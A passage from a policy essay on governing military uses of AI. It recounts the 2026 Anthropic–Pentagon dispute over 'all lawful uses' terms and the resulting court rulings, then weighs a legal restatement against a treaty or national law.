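Some of these promises are already gaining legal force. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable models can show compliance by signing a code of practice that requires a safety framework. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework. Stelling and colleagues add that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. A law like this makes promises binding, but it may also give companies a reason to promise less. Minimum requirements in the law would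 reduce that incentive.

### When the customer rejects the supplier's terms

Contracts were the most effective way to influence security companies. In 2026, by contrast, an AI developer tried to use a contract to limit what the Pentagon could do with its model.

The most detailed account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's terms for these customers allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

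In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of its AI model, Claude. The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare, and that AI allows surveillance that existing law was not written to address. In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract.

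On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. Otherwise, he said, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The Pentagon formally applied the label on 3 March, relying on two statutes that Anthropic had to challenge in different courts.

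| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision or step |
|---|---|---|
| March | Federal district court, California | Blocks the measures while the case proceeds |
| 8 April | Federal appeals court, Washington | Refuses to suspend the label under the other statute |
| 27 August | Federal district court, California | Rules for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| 25 September | Federal appeals court, Washington | Upholds Claude's exclusion by two votes to one |
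| 13 October | Federal appeals court, Washington | Anthropic asks for a rehearing |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, had denied the company a fair procedure, and had misused the statute. The Pentagon had first warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. It had dropped that argument by the time of the ruling, because nobody disputed that Anthropic could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government argued instead that a future version might be sabotaged before delivery. Lin stressed that the Pentagon was still free to choose another supplier.

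The appeals court in Washington was more deferential. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court reasoned that weighing the risks of a new technology was the Secretary's responsibility and that he had stayed within his powers. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Anthropic's petition for rehearing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The petition was still pending in late November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably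 take the case.

There is a serious argument for the government's position. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses. International law gives him some support, because a state is responsible for its armed forces' strikes and a supplier normally is not. The state's responsibility is a good reason to change suppliers, which Anthropic had offered to help with, but a much weaker reason to forbid every military contractor from doing unrelated business with the company.

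The dispute shows how little one developer's terms can restrain a government that has other suppliers. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised its concerns, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. The contract's value was a small part of the pressure on Anthropic, which told the court that the wider measures could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. A limit that all the leading developers adopted would be harder to evade, and there are few enough of them that this is conceivable. But a government could respond to a joint refusal as harshly as it did to Anthropic's.

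Enforcement is also difficult. Anthropic's restrictions were purely contractual, and it could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. In a study of Microsoft's work for Israel, Ganeeva likewise notes that the company has little visibility once customers run its technology on their own systems. A supplier has more power to enforce its restrictions when it runs the service itself. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military unit, after press reports that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers.

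An "all lawful uses" clause makes the law the only limit on the customer, so the content of the law matters much more, which is an argument for a restatement. But a restatement could offer little on Anthropic's two limits. States have not agreed whether the law already requires human control over autonomous weapons, and surveillance of Americans by their own government is mainly a matter for American law. A restatement could do more for duties that the Pentagon already accepts, such as the legal review of new weapons. A developer could ask its customer to confirm in the contract that it has carried out the review, and a government would find that harder to refuse than a new prohibition.

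### The case for a restatement now

A restatement could be ready fairly soon, since the Montreux talks took less than three years. Speed matters because AI developers release new models much faster than governments negotiate treaties. The text would give export officials, procurement officers and defence lawyers a common list of duties. It would also make it harder for governments to plead ignorance in disputes over due diligence, because a government that had endorsed a text on the dangers of unreleased models could hardly claim later that it had no reason to ask about them.

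The best argument against a restatement is that governments would agree most easily on rules that are already clear. Hardly anyone disputes, for example, that humanitarian law covers an army's software. A clear text would help most on the duty of a developer's home state to prevent harm abroad, but the United States, home to the leading developers, would probably insist on wording too vague to have any effect. Experts could write a firmer rule without governments, but it would face the same objection as the Tallinn Manual's rules on sovereignty and due diligence, that it goes beyond what states accept as law.

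A second risk is that readers will see a long list of duties, with nothing about training dangerous models, and conclude that states have no responsibility for such training. This risk was smaller for security companies, since murder by a guard was already a crime almost everywhere.

### The case for a treaty or national law first

Only new law can fill those gaps, and usually only national law binds companies directly. The record of voluntary promises strengthens the case for new law. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including senior staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, called for an international agreement on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. They warned that meaningful human control over AI will become increasingly difficult, according to MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025). Governments had not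 concluded such an agreement by early December 2026.

One objection to a treaty is that it will be slow, like the UN's talks on private military companies, and that the most important states may stay out. Most of the leading AI developers are in the United States and China, so a treaty would leave out much of the industry if either country did not join.

This reply is much weaker against national law. The EU and California have already legislated, and their laws cover companies based elsewhere that sell or operate there. But a legislature can repeal or narrow its laws, as the EU did with its rules on companies' supply chains, and a developer's home government may decide not to act. A foreign state that suffers harm would then still have to rely on general international law, the same unsettled law that a restatement would try to describe.

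### The case for doing both

A restatement and a treaty can support each other if they serve different purposes. States could restate their existing duties and add good practices on testing, release and incident reporting, which legislatures could copy into binding law. They could keep a treaty for the few things that existing law does not cover. African governments later used the wording of the principles on internal displacement in their own treaty, which shows that a restatement can lead to new law. The red lines appeal's signatories similarly want an agreement that builds on existing frameworks and corporate commitments and enforces them.

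One practical objection is that many foreign ministries could not staff two more negotiations. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that only a few states take part continuously in the main international work on AI. This is a reason to give the restatement to a small group of governments or experts and leave legislation to parliaments, which need not wait for the restatement.

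The stronger objection is that opponents of new rules will use a restatement to argue that existing law is already sufficient. Russia has made that argument about autonomous weapons, and Ganeeva describes Israel taking a similar position on military AI in general. The drafters could make this harder by listing the questions that existing law does not answer, because the text would then include reasons for a treaty. Neither the Montreux Document nor the Tallinn Manuals did this systematically. States negotiating by consensus might refuse to include such a list, because some of them benefit from the gaps, but experts writing in their own names could include it without states' approval.
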